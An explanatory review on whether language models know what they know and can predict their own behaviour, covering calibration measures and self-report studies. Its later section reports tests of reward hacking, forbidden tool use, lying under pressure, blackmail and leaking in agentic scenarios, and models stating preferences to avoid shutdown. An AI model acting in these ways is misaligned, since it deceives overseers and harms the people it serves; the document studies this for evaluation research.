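# What language models know about their own knowledge and about their own goals

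## Two kinds of question about oneself, and how the answers are scored

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks and will answer questions about almost anything, including themselves. A self-report is a model's statement about what it knows, what it would do or what it prefers. Developers and safety researchers would like to rely on self-reports because asking a model takes far less work than testing it, and some situations are hard to test.

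A model can be asked "Do you know who won this election?" or "Would you give up a correct answer if the user pushed back?" Both questions ask for a fact about the model, and it might answer either with a confident sentence beginning with "I". But whether the first answer is true depends on what the model knows, while the truth of the second depends on what it would do when challenged.

### What makes an answer true

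A model does not always give the same answer twice, because at each step it computes probabilities for the possible next pieces of text and draws one of them. A researcher can therefore ask it the election question many times and count the correct answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) drew 30 answers to each question and used the share that were correct as the true value of "I know". If 20 of the 30 were correct, that value was two thirds. The researchers then trained models to give, before answering, a probability that they know the answer, called P(IK). For a question with 20 correct answers, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know".

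The same study used P(True), the probability a model gives that a particular proposed answer is correct. P(True) appears to concern the world, because whether George Washington was the first president of the United States does not depend on which model is asked. P(IK) does depend on the model, because different models know different things. Even so, the share of correct answers is an imperfect measure of knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with a counterexample in which a model is asked to name a composite (non-prime) number between 1 and 100. Picking numbers at random would succeed about three times in four.

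The true answer to the pushback question is a rate of behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measure it with questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. For each subject, they ask the model 20 questions, have a user insist that a different option is correct, and count how many of its initially correct answers the model abandons. They also describe the situation to the model and ask in how many out of 100 "situations like this" it would abandon a correct answer. They can then compare this self-prediction with the measured rate.

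Unlike the election question, which is about one prompt that a researcher can repeat, the pushback question is about a whole class of conversations, so no single conversation could make "30 times in 100" true.

### Dispositions, preferences and goals

Giving way under pushback is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Researchers can check dispositions directly by measuring how often the behaviour occurs. This requires a set of situations, a rule for what counts as the behaviour, and enough trials.

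Preferences take more interpretation to score. A stated preference is what a model says it prefers, and a revealed preference is what its choices in concrete situations show. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reviews literature reporting that the two often diverge in language models, as they do in people. We can count a model's choices, but we have to partly infer the preference behind them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences estimated from dedicated questioning with the same models' play in strategic games. When the models had no special instructions, their answers suggested more concern for others and for the environment than their play did. That gap may partly reflect what the models favour and partly reflect poor decisions, but the study's method does not uniquely determine how much each contributes.

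A goal here is an outcome that a model's behaviour tends to bring about across situations. This definition does not require conscious wanting. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a richer notion, common in cognitive science and computer science, of a goal as a cognitive state that combines with knowledge of the world to organise purposeful behaviour.

Counting a model's actions is not enough to show that it has a goal, even in the thin sense. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a model to move through a small grid to a target square. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The model reached the target in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. The model may have had a second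 goal of collecting keys, or it may only have absorbed, from a lot of text about games, that keys tend to matter. The counts are consistent with both explanations, and the researchers note that there is no established method for attributing goals reliably. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and only indicates how well some formal model fits the system.

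Researchers can compare a model's self-report about a disposition with a measurement, but they can compare a self-report about a goal only with an inference, usually one drawn from measured dispositions. Most of the experimental evidence bearing on goals is therefore evidence about dispositions.

### Where the answers come from

Two stages of training shape what a model says about itself. In the first, pre-training, developers show the network the opening of a document and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its computation, so that it better predicts what comes next. They repeat this over a vast amount of text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that nothing in this procedure separates a question from an answer or a user from a machine.

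Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant with a certain character. It typically starts with curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well, and continues with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which strengthens the kinds of answers that people rate highly. *Who Put the I in AI?* stresses that nobody checks the model's internal states during this phase. A model may therefore say "I would never do that" only because similar sentences earned good ratings.

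Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It is part of post-training, but researchers also use it in experiments. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, used it to teach models to estimate P(IK).

A forward pass is one run of the network's computation, which takes in the text so far and produces the next piece. A reply of a few sentences takes dozens of passes. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the two kinds of question differ in whether the property asked about is present in a single pass. A property of the response to one prompt is present in the forward pass that produces the response, while a rate across many contexts exists only in the weights as a whole. This is their interpretation of their results, and they did not observe it inside a network.

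### Scoring answers about knowledge

Calibration is how well stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. When a calibrated model gives answers a 70% chance of being right, 70% of them are right. Discrimination is how well a score separates one kind of case from another, here right answers from wrong ones. A model can have either without the other. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the simplest case, a model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers to trust.

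The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability, compares the average stated probability in each bin with the observed frequency of right answers there, and averages the gaps:

ECE = mean over bins of |stated probability − observed frequency|

Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Other papers, including *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), use ten equal-width bins and weight each gap by the number of predictions in the bin. This choice affects the ECE, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

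The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it needs no bins. Lower is better, and always stating 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. Calibration and discrimination both affect the score.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the proportion of these bets that would be won, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

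An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. Models A and B give the same answers to five questions, three right and two wrong, but state different levels of confidence.

| Question | Answer | A's confidence | B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of a national election | right | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Capital of a large country | right | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Year of a minor treaty | wrong | 0.6 | 0.7 |
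| Author of a little-read novel | right | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Winner of a local chess tournament | wrong | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Model A assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 0. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. Its Brier score is 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 0.5 every time.

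Model B's answers fall into two bins, with confidence above and below 0.5. In the upper bin, the average confidence is 0.8 and 2/3 of the answers are right, a gap of 0.13. In the lower bin, the average confidence is 0.3 and 1/2 are right, a gap of 0.2. Weighted by bin size, the ECE is 0.16, clearly worse than A's. But B is more useful than A for deciding which answers to double-check, because its right answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones in five of the six possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83. Its Brier score is 0.19.

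A low ECE by itself is weak evidence that a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can push its ECE towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. They also point out that confidence can mean the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, a percentage it states in the text, or hedging that a reader notices. A model may be well calibrated in one of these senses and badly calibrated in another.

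### Scoring answers about behaviour

For dispositions, the model predicts a rate for each condition, such as each exam subject. Blandfort and Pawar mainly use the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured rates, which runs from −1 to +1 and is high when the model predicts higher rates for the subjects in which it gives way more often. Like AUROC for knowledge, correlation measures how well the predictions distinguish between cases. Two other measures show how far the predictions are from the measured rates. Signed bias is the mean of (predicted − measured), so a negative value means understatement, and mean absolute error is the average size of the error in either direction.

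Suppose a model gives way at the rates in the second column below, and consider three sets of self-predictions it might offer.

| Subject | Measured rate | "Never" | "Always 30%" | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 10% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| History | 20% | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| Physics | 30% | 0% | 30% | 5% |
| Law | 40% | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| Moral philosophy | 50% | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| **Correlation** | | undefined | undefined | +0.90 |
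| **Signed bias** (points) | | −30 | 0 | −20 |
| **Mean absolute error** (points) | | 30 | 12 | 20 |

The correlation divides by the spread of the predictions. Constant predictions, whether "never" or 30%, have no spread, so the result is zero divided by zero. Blandfort and Pawar score such cases as zero, which is reasonable because a constant gives no usable ordering. This happens in practice. In their study, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted 0% for every subject. Like model A, the "always 30%" column is right on average but useless for telling one subject from another. The varied predictions get the order nearly right but badly understate the behaviour, which the correlation alone doesn't show.

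Measured rates also contain noise. With 20 trials and a true rate of 30%, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so even a perfect forecaster would score a correlation below 1. Blandfort and Pawar use simulation to estimate the correlation a perfect forecaster could reach, which they call the noise ceiling, and drop the cases where it is below about 0.71. Otherwise, a low correlation might mean only that there was little stable behaviour to predict.

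### Privileged access

A good score does not show how the model achieved it. A model may give low confidence on a question about an obscure treaty because such questions are hard for everyone, and Kadavath and colleagues raise this worry about their own measure, P(IK). Privileged access requires more than a good score. It is a way of knowing one's own states that an outside observer with the same public evidence lacks.

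The idea comes from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) divides it into two claims, that knowledge of one's own mind is especially secure and that people sometimes gain it by a method nobody else can use. Most philosophers accept both, but Gilbert Ryle thought that knowing oneself differs from knowing other people at most in degree, since each of us is always present to watch our own behaviour. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that people choosing among identical products credited their choice to quality, when the products' position had apparently driven it.

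Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether language models have privileged access to facts about themselves. They fine-tuned one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts about the first, then compared how well each predicted the first model's behaviour on new tasks. If the first model predicts better, it probably has some source of information beyond the facts both were trained on. A model that correctly says "I am GPT-4o" gives no evidence of such a source, because it could have learned this from its training data or its instructions.

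In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) add the condition that the model's process must be more reliable than any that a third party could run with equal or less computation. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person correctly reports a fever, but anyone in the room could have done the same by reading the thermometer.

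Blandfort and Pawar use a simpler control, the generic-agent question, which replaces "you" with "capable AI agents in general". If the generic answers predict a model's behaviour as well as its answers about itself do, the self-report is no evidence that the model knows anything specific about itself.

Using these measures, researchers have found that large models judge fairly well whether they can answer a factual question, but that what they say they would do is barely related to what they then do. The second kind of question is the one that matters for learning a model's goals, and its answers are much harder to check by other means. Should we expect a model that does well on the first kind to do well on the second?

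## How well models judge what they know

Most of the case that models judge their own knowledge fairly well goes back to a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues. They tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (roughly, the network's weights). Nearly all the experiments used base models, which have gone through pre-training but not post-training. The study starts with ordinary exam questions and moves in stages to testing whether a model can tell, before answering, if it will get the answer right.

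### Judging a given answer

In the easiest test, the researchers gave a model a question, such as who was the first president of the United States, with possible answers labelled (A), (B) and (C). They then recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter as its next piece of text. For the larger models, these probabilities closely matched how often the answers were correct across many subjects, even on TruthfulQA, whose questions play on popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

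The models were better calibrated when they answered with the letter of an option than when they had to copy out the option in full. A model that writes out its answer divides its probability among "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and every other phrasing, so the probability of any one phrasing is a poor guide to how sure the model is.

A model can also do well on this test by comparing the options without judging whether any is right. Kadavath and colleagues checked for this by replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions dropped a lot, and calibration got much worse. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and including 20 solved examples in the prompt did not help.

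Asking the model whether a single proposed answer was true or false, a measure called P(True), worked better. When the proposed answers came from existing tests, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

Models had more trouble judging their own answers, because a model's mistakes are answers it rated as plausible. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them. Without solved examples, P(True), the probability a model gives that an answer is true, stayed close to 50% for typical answers. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less to help models separate right answers from wrong ones.

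Showing the model several of its own attempts helped further. For instance, it might answer a question about the third US president with James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. The researchers listed all five answers and then asked the model whether "James Monroe" was correct. This improved P(True) significantly on short answers, presumably in part because repeated answers are more likely to be right, but it helped less with long answers such as computer programs. With these methods, the answers that a model rated more than 50% likely to be correct were right much more often than its answers in general, and the difference grew with model size.

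### Predicting whether an answer will come

P(True) needs an answer to judge, whereas P(IK) is an estimate from the question alone. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues gave the network an additional output, called a value head, which turns the network's internal state at the end of the question into a single probability. They then fine-tuned the head and the rest of the network together on the "I know" and "I don't know" labels described in the previous section. For each copy of a question, the training procedure penalised the estimate p by

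loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for "I know" and 0 for "I don't know". If 20 of the 30 copies carry the first label, the average loss is lowest at p = 2/3. The yes-or-no labels therefore act together as a soft label, teaching the model a probability.

The researchers first trained P(IK) only on trivia questions and tested it on other tasks. They then repeated the training with four kinds of task: trivia, arithmetic, story completion (supplying the last word of a passage) and short Python programs. Neither round of training included maths word problems. The results for the largest model were as follows.

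| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model was better at telling which arithmetic problems it could solve than which trivia questions it could answer. But its probabilities for arithmetic were still well off, since further training cut their Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. On story completion, P(IK) was low for nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 0.5.

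Only the last row measures transfer to an unfamiliar task in both rounds. Training on more kinds of task raised the AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The Brier scores in that row also overstate how well it judged its knowledge, because it failed most of the problems and could score well just by giving low estimates. So the ability transferred only partly, even between two kinds of question about knowledge.

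P(IK) responded sensibly to information in the prompt. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training had used only questions without added text. Hints had a similar effect on maths problems. Correct hints raised P(IK) the most, misleading hints raised it less, and hints from a different problem lowered it. P(IK) therefore reflects whether the model can answer using the information in the prompt, as well as what it has memorised. A comparison of two models also found that a small part of P(IK) was specific to the model being asked.

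### Assistants and confidence in words

People mostly use assistants, not base models, and Kadavath and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback seemed to ruin calibration. It concentrates a model's probability on the responses that earn the most reward, so the model looks far too sure of itself. But a simple adjustment largely repaired this on three different tests. A network computes a score z for each possible next piece of text and converts the scores into probabilities:

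p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T, called the temperature, is normally 1, and higher values flatten the probabilities. The researchers set it to 2.5. With two options, this turns a probability of 95% into 76% and one of 99% into 86%. The order of the options stays the same, so the adjustment can only work if the model still has the relevant information and is merely overconfident. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that this kind of adjustment couldn't undo.

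Users see what the assistant writes, not these probabilities, and researchers later studied separately whether a model can put its confidence into words. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state how confident it was. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the model stayed moderately well calibrated on unfamiliar questions. Later studies were less encouraging. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a 2026 survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues, describes overconfidence as well documented, on most tasks for smaller models and on hard tasks for larger ones. It also reports that stated confidence often fails to match the model's own uncertainty. For example, a model might answer the same question differently each time and still write that it is certain.

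GPT-3 is long obsolete, and many of the other models in this literature have successors, so the exact scores are now only of historical interest. But what an assistant tells its user still differs from the information in the network's probabilities.

### How often current models guess

The most up-to-date figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test, which has 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces one that asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis then computes what it calls the hallucination rate:

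rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + unanswered)

One way to measure how well a model judges what it knows is to take the questions it failed to get right and count how often it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. In November 2025, this rate was 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 64% for xAI's Grok 4, the two models with the most correct answers. It was 26% for Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16% of all the questions right.

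The next table gives late-2026 rates from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before answering.

| Model | Developer | Effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | 59% |
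| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% |

The guessing rate depends on how much a model knows as well as how well it judges its own knowledge, so ranking models by this rate does not rank them on self-knowledge alone. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% sure of its answers to 50 questions out of 100 and 10% sure on the other 50. It answers the first 50, getting 45 right and 5 wrong, and declines the rest, so its guessing rate is 5/55, or 9%. If it then learns enough to be 90% sure on 90 questions, it gets 81 right and 9 wrong and declines 10. Its guessing rate rises to 9/19, or 47%, even though it judges its own knowledge as well as before.

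Something similar may be true of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which has the best overall result on the test. At its highest setting it answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67. It must therefore answer about 12% of the questions wrongly, which implies a guessing rate of roughly 57%. But about 87% of its definite answers are right, so a model with good judgement could reasonably choose to give them.

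Guessing rates also depend on how willing a model is to answer. If a test adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. If the test counts only right answers, guessing never lowers the score. Jackson and colleagues, following earlier work by Kalai and others, suspect that tests of this second kind have encouraged models to guess. A model may therefore guess even when it has a usable sense of its limits. Declining to answer also distorts the figures, since a model that never answered would have a guessing rate of zero. The third-lowest rate on the current list is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by today's standards.

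*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, shows how widely models differ in their willingness to guess. On another set of factual questions, all six Jais 3 models mostly abstained when they could not give the right answer, while two of the three leading models in the comparison nearly always guessed. To tell which models know their limits, we would also need to know how many of the declined questions each would have answered correctly, which the guessing rate does not measure.

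### Forecasting success on longer tasks

A model may already have most of what it needs to judge a trivia answer, which is only a few words long. Predicting the outcome of work with many steps is harder. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, began with 1,140 short Python tasks. They asked each model for its probability of success on each task and separately had it attempt the task. They switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before forecasting. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't.

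They then offered the models a series of nine paid contracts, each for one programming task. A model earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure, and the researchers picked the tasks so that it could do half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all, while perfect judgement would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model could see the results of earlier contracts.

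By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 continued much as before and made roughly no profit. Sonnet had become more cautious, but it was no better at recognising which tasks it could do, as its AUROC did not improve. The models' decisions were broadly consistent with the probabilities they stated, which suggests that they used those probabilities in deciding, but the probabilities were too high.

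In the last experiment, models worked on 499 real software problems and updated their forecasts after every action. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, partly because their confidence gradually rose even on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve during the work. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others, and Liu and colleagues likewise cite work in which long reasoning improved performance but made self-assessment worse.

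The newest models in that study are about a year old. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harder test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, run in August 2026. The researchers asked the model to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They then removed problems that others had already solved or that were not clearly stated, which left 87. The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine, with proofs checked by computer.

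| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, much worse than the roughly 0.09 it would have scored by forecasting 10% for every problem. They had some value as a ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, though, the AUROC could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction.

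Letting the model pick its own problems probably made it look more overconfident than it would have on a list drawn up by someone else, because a model that picks problems it thinks it has a good chance of solving will tend to pick ones where it overrates that chance. Still, the researchers describe a recognisable mistake, in which the model found a plausible way to reduce a problem to a simpler one and treated that as nearly a proof.

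### Acting on what it knows

A model could state sensible probabilities and then ignore them, or have a useful internal signal of uncertainty that it never puts into words. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests how models act instead of relying on what they say. It adapts a method from research on animals, which can't be asked how sure they are but can decline a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on some practice questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the team to get as many right as possible. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should hand over the questions it would get wrong.

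Ackerman had tested the 17 models on the same questions beforehand, and measured how closely their decisions to answer or delegate matched those earlier results, after controlling for visible clues to difficulty such as topic and question length. Most recent models did better than chance on at least some question sets, but the highest correlation was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. For some models, Ackerman could also compare the decisions with how evenly the model had spread its probability over the options in the earlier test, and that correlation reached nearly 0.5. The decisions were therefore more closely related to the models' uncertainty than to whether their earlier answers were correct. This makes sense, because the uncertainty was only a rough guide to which answers were correct.

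Some models also had a habit of hardly ever delegating, even to a teammate with a perfect record. An interim report on these experiments, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too many questions, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too few. As with the guessing rates, a model's behavior depends on how cautious it is as well as on what it can tell about itself.

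*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether 16 models act on their limits in tasks that combine two skills. Wang first measured each model's accuracy in eight subject areas and called an area weak if the model scored below its own median there. In the main experiment, the models could answer unaided, use a tool or ask for human review. They answered unaided and were wrong on 60% of the task parts in their weak areas. Telling a model its own scores made no significant difference. When an outside system used the scores to decide which parts the model could answer alone, the failure rate fell to 14%.

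That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure counts only wrong answers given unaided. A system that stops models from answering unaided in weak areas is bound to lower it, and the correct answers lost as a result aren't counted. It is more informative that the scores didn't help, because the models had the relevant facts about themselves in the prompt and made little use of them. The models were also poor at predicting their results on tasks that combined subjects. In the larger version of that test, every model's average confidence was above 73%, but none reached 54% accuracy.

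This seems to conflict with Barkan and colleagues' finding that models choose sensibly given their stated confidence. Differences between the set-ups may explain why. In the contract experiments, models had to give a probability for the particular task, right next to a decision with an explicit penalty for failure. In MIRROR, a model had to infer from a general score for a subject how uncertain to be about the question at hand, and it was shown no such penalty.

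### How far "fairly good" is deserved

Models judge what they know best when they rank short questions by how likely they are to answer them correctly. The evidence is strongest for multiple-choice questions and for P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, after training on similar questions. The evidence is weaker for open-ended work, where models still rank tasks better than chance but often greatly overestimate how often they will succeed.

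How well models judge what they know also varies from model to model. Kadavath and colleagues found that this ability improved steadily with size within a single family of models, but the pattern has not held generally. Jackson and colleagues found that more capable models did not reliably have lower guessing rates. In Barkan and colleagues' programming forecasts, more capable Claude models did better, while OpenAI's and Meta's models showed no trend.

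Overconfidence is easier to correct than poor discrimination. Anyone with a record of a model's past forecasts and results can lower its next forecasts on similar tasks, much as the temperature adjustment does.

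## How poorly models report what they would do

In 2022, before language models could do anything to prevent being shut down, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave them questionnaires that included questions about it. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and models trained with more reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown.

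Perez himself soon cautioned against reading these answers as a warning about what models would do if they got the chance. Perez and Long (2023) argue in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* that such statements could come from the human writing in the training data, or from raters who reward some statements about desires and discourage others. If a model writes "I want a glass of water", that is little reason to think it wants water. By the same argument, an assistant's assurance that it doesn't mind being replaced is weak evidence. Testing either statement requires measuring the model's behaviour.

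### Nine tests and twelve models

Blandfort and Pawar did this on a large scale, comparing predictions with measured rates of behaviour in nine tests.

| Test | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|
| Demographic bias | How much more often the model favours one group than another for a loan, a job or parole |
| Misuse under pressure | Use of a forbidden tool when a safe one would work as well |
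| Knowledge | Correct answers to exam questions |
| Sycophancy | Correct answers dropped after a user objects |
| Reward hacking | Choice of an exam answer the model believes is wrong but that earns more points |
| Airline policy | Forbidden changes to a customer's booking |
| Airline transfers | Customers passed on to a human agent |
| Lying under pressure | Statements that contradict what the model says when asked neutrally |
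| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking documents or letting someone die |

Six of the twelve entries were small and mid-sized models. The other six were three leading models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with extended reasoning off and once with a little of it, because reasoning can change how a model behaves.

The researchers tried fifteen ways of predicting the measured rates. In some, they asked the model about itself and gave it a description of the situation, its own results under other conditions, or the exact test questions. In others, they asked about AI agents in general, asked a different model, or tested the model on newly written scenarios of the same kind.

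With so many methods and tests, some combination was bound to look good by luck. Blandfort and Pawar therefore chose the settings for each method on one part of the data, wrote down what they expected to find, and then tested each method once on the rest. Nine of their thirteen expectations held, one held partly and three failed. They also left out 15 of the 108 model-test pairings, nine because the model never showed the behaviour and six because the measurements were too noisy to tell where the model showed it more.

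### One prediction, step by step

For a single school subject, such as geography, the rate to predict in the sycophancy test is how often the model drops a correct answer when a user objects.

The researchers describe the situation to Llama 3.3 70B and ask how often it would switch to the user's answer. It answers 0%, and gives the same answer when they ask about a capable AI assistant instead. Next, they show it the actual questions and objections one at a time, ask how likely it is to switch on each, and average its answers. Finally, without asking Llama anything, they calculate how often the other models switched in geography.

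Llama gave the same 0% for every subject, so its self-reports scored zero. Across subjects, its predictions from the exact questions correlated with its behaviour at +0.20, while the other models' average correlated with Llama's behaviour at +0.37. Llama's behaviour did vary reliably between subjects, which the researchers required to include a model.

### Whose behaviour do the answers describe?

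The other models and tests gave similar results. The table shows the average correlation with measured behaviour for the main methods.

| Who makes the prediction, and from what | About whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from a description | Itself | +0.04 |
| The model, from a description | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model, from its results under other conditions | Itself | +0.19 |
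| Claude Sonnet 4, from the same results | The model | +0.28 |
| The model, from the exact test items | Itself | +0.24 |
| The model, from the exact test items | AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models, from the exact test items | Themselves | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | – | +0.53 |

A correlation of +0.04 is close to useless. Seeing the exact test items helps, but a correlation of +0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in behaviour. Measurement noise explains little of these low correlations, because the typical score was about a quarter of what a perfect forecaster could have reached.

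On the same items, a model's answers about capable AI agents in general predicted its own behaviour at least as well as its answers about itself did. The general question did better by 0.03, a difference small enough to be chance. Using the word "you" did make the answers more flattering.

Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour even better, partly because averaging several models' answers tends to cancel out their errors. A fairer test compares each model's answers with its own behaviour and with every other model's. If the answers drew on self-knowledge, they should match the model's own behaviour best. They correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (+0.25) as with the model's own (+0.27).

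Models also had no advantage when reading their own records. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the models' behaviour from these records better than the models themselves did, but it may be better at reading such data. To control for this, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. The models predicted behaviour about equally well from their own records (a correlation of +0.24) and from the others' (+0.25).

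The vagueness of the descriptions probably explains only part of the models' poor self-reports. The models may have had different situations in mind from the ones tested, and answered accurately about those. When the researchers wrote new scenarios from the same descriptions and tested the models on them, the results had a correlation of only +0.14 with the original measurements, so even a model that knew exactly how it would act in such scenarios might have scored badly. But if vagueness were the main problem, the self-reports should have matched the models' behaviour in the new scenarios, and mostly they didn't. On sycophancy they matched neither set, and on reward hacking and airline policy they fitted the original test better. Only the demographic bias results fitted this explanation. Vagueness also can't explain why the models' predictions were weak even after they had seen the exact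 items.

### Other models as a reference point

The best predictor in the table is the average of what other models did under the same conditions. It would be unfair to require self-reports to beat this average, because computing it means running the test whose results it predicts, and self-reports are meant to make that unnecessary. The average also captures whatever makes a situation hard or tempting for every model. A model might know well how it differs from other models and still predict its own behavior less accurately than the average does, because it doesn't know which exam subjects are hard.

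The other models' average captures what models share, so a self-report that contains knowledge of the particular model should improve on a prediction that already uses that average. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after removing what a third can explain. The correlation was +0.04 for self-reports from a description, with an uncertainty range that included zero. It was +0.12 for predictions from the exact items, which is small but probably real. This may still not be self-knowledge, because a model could get the same result by noticing something in the questions that the average misses.

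The researchers also used the average to estimate how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

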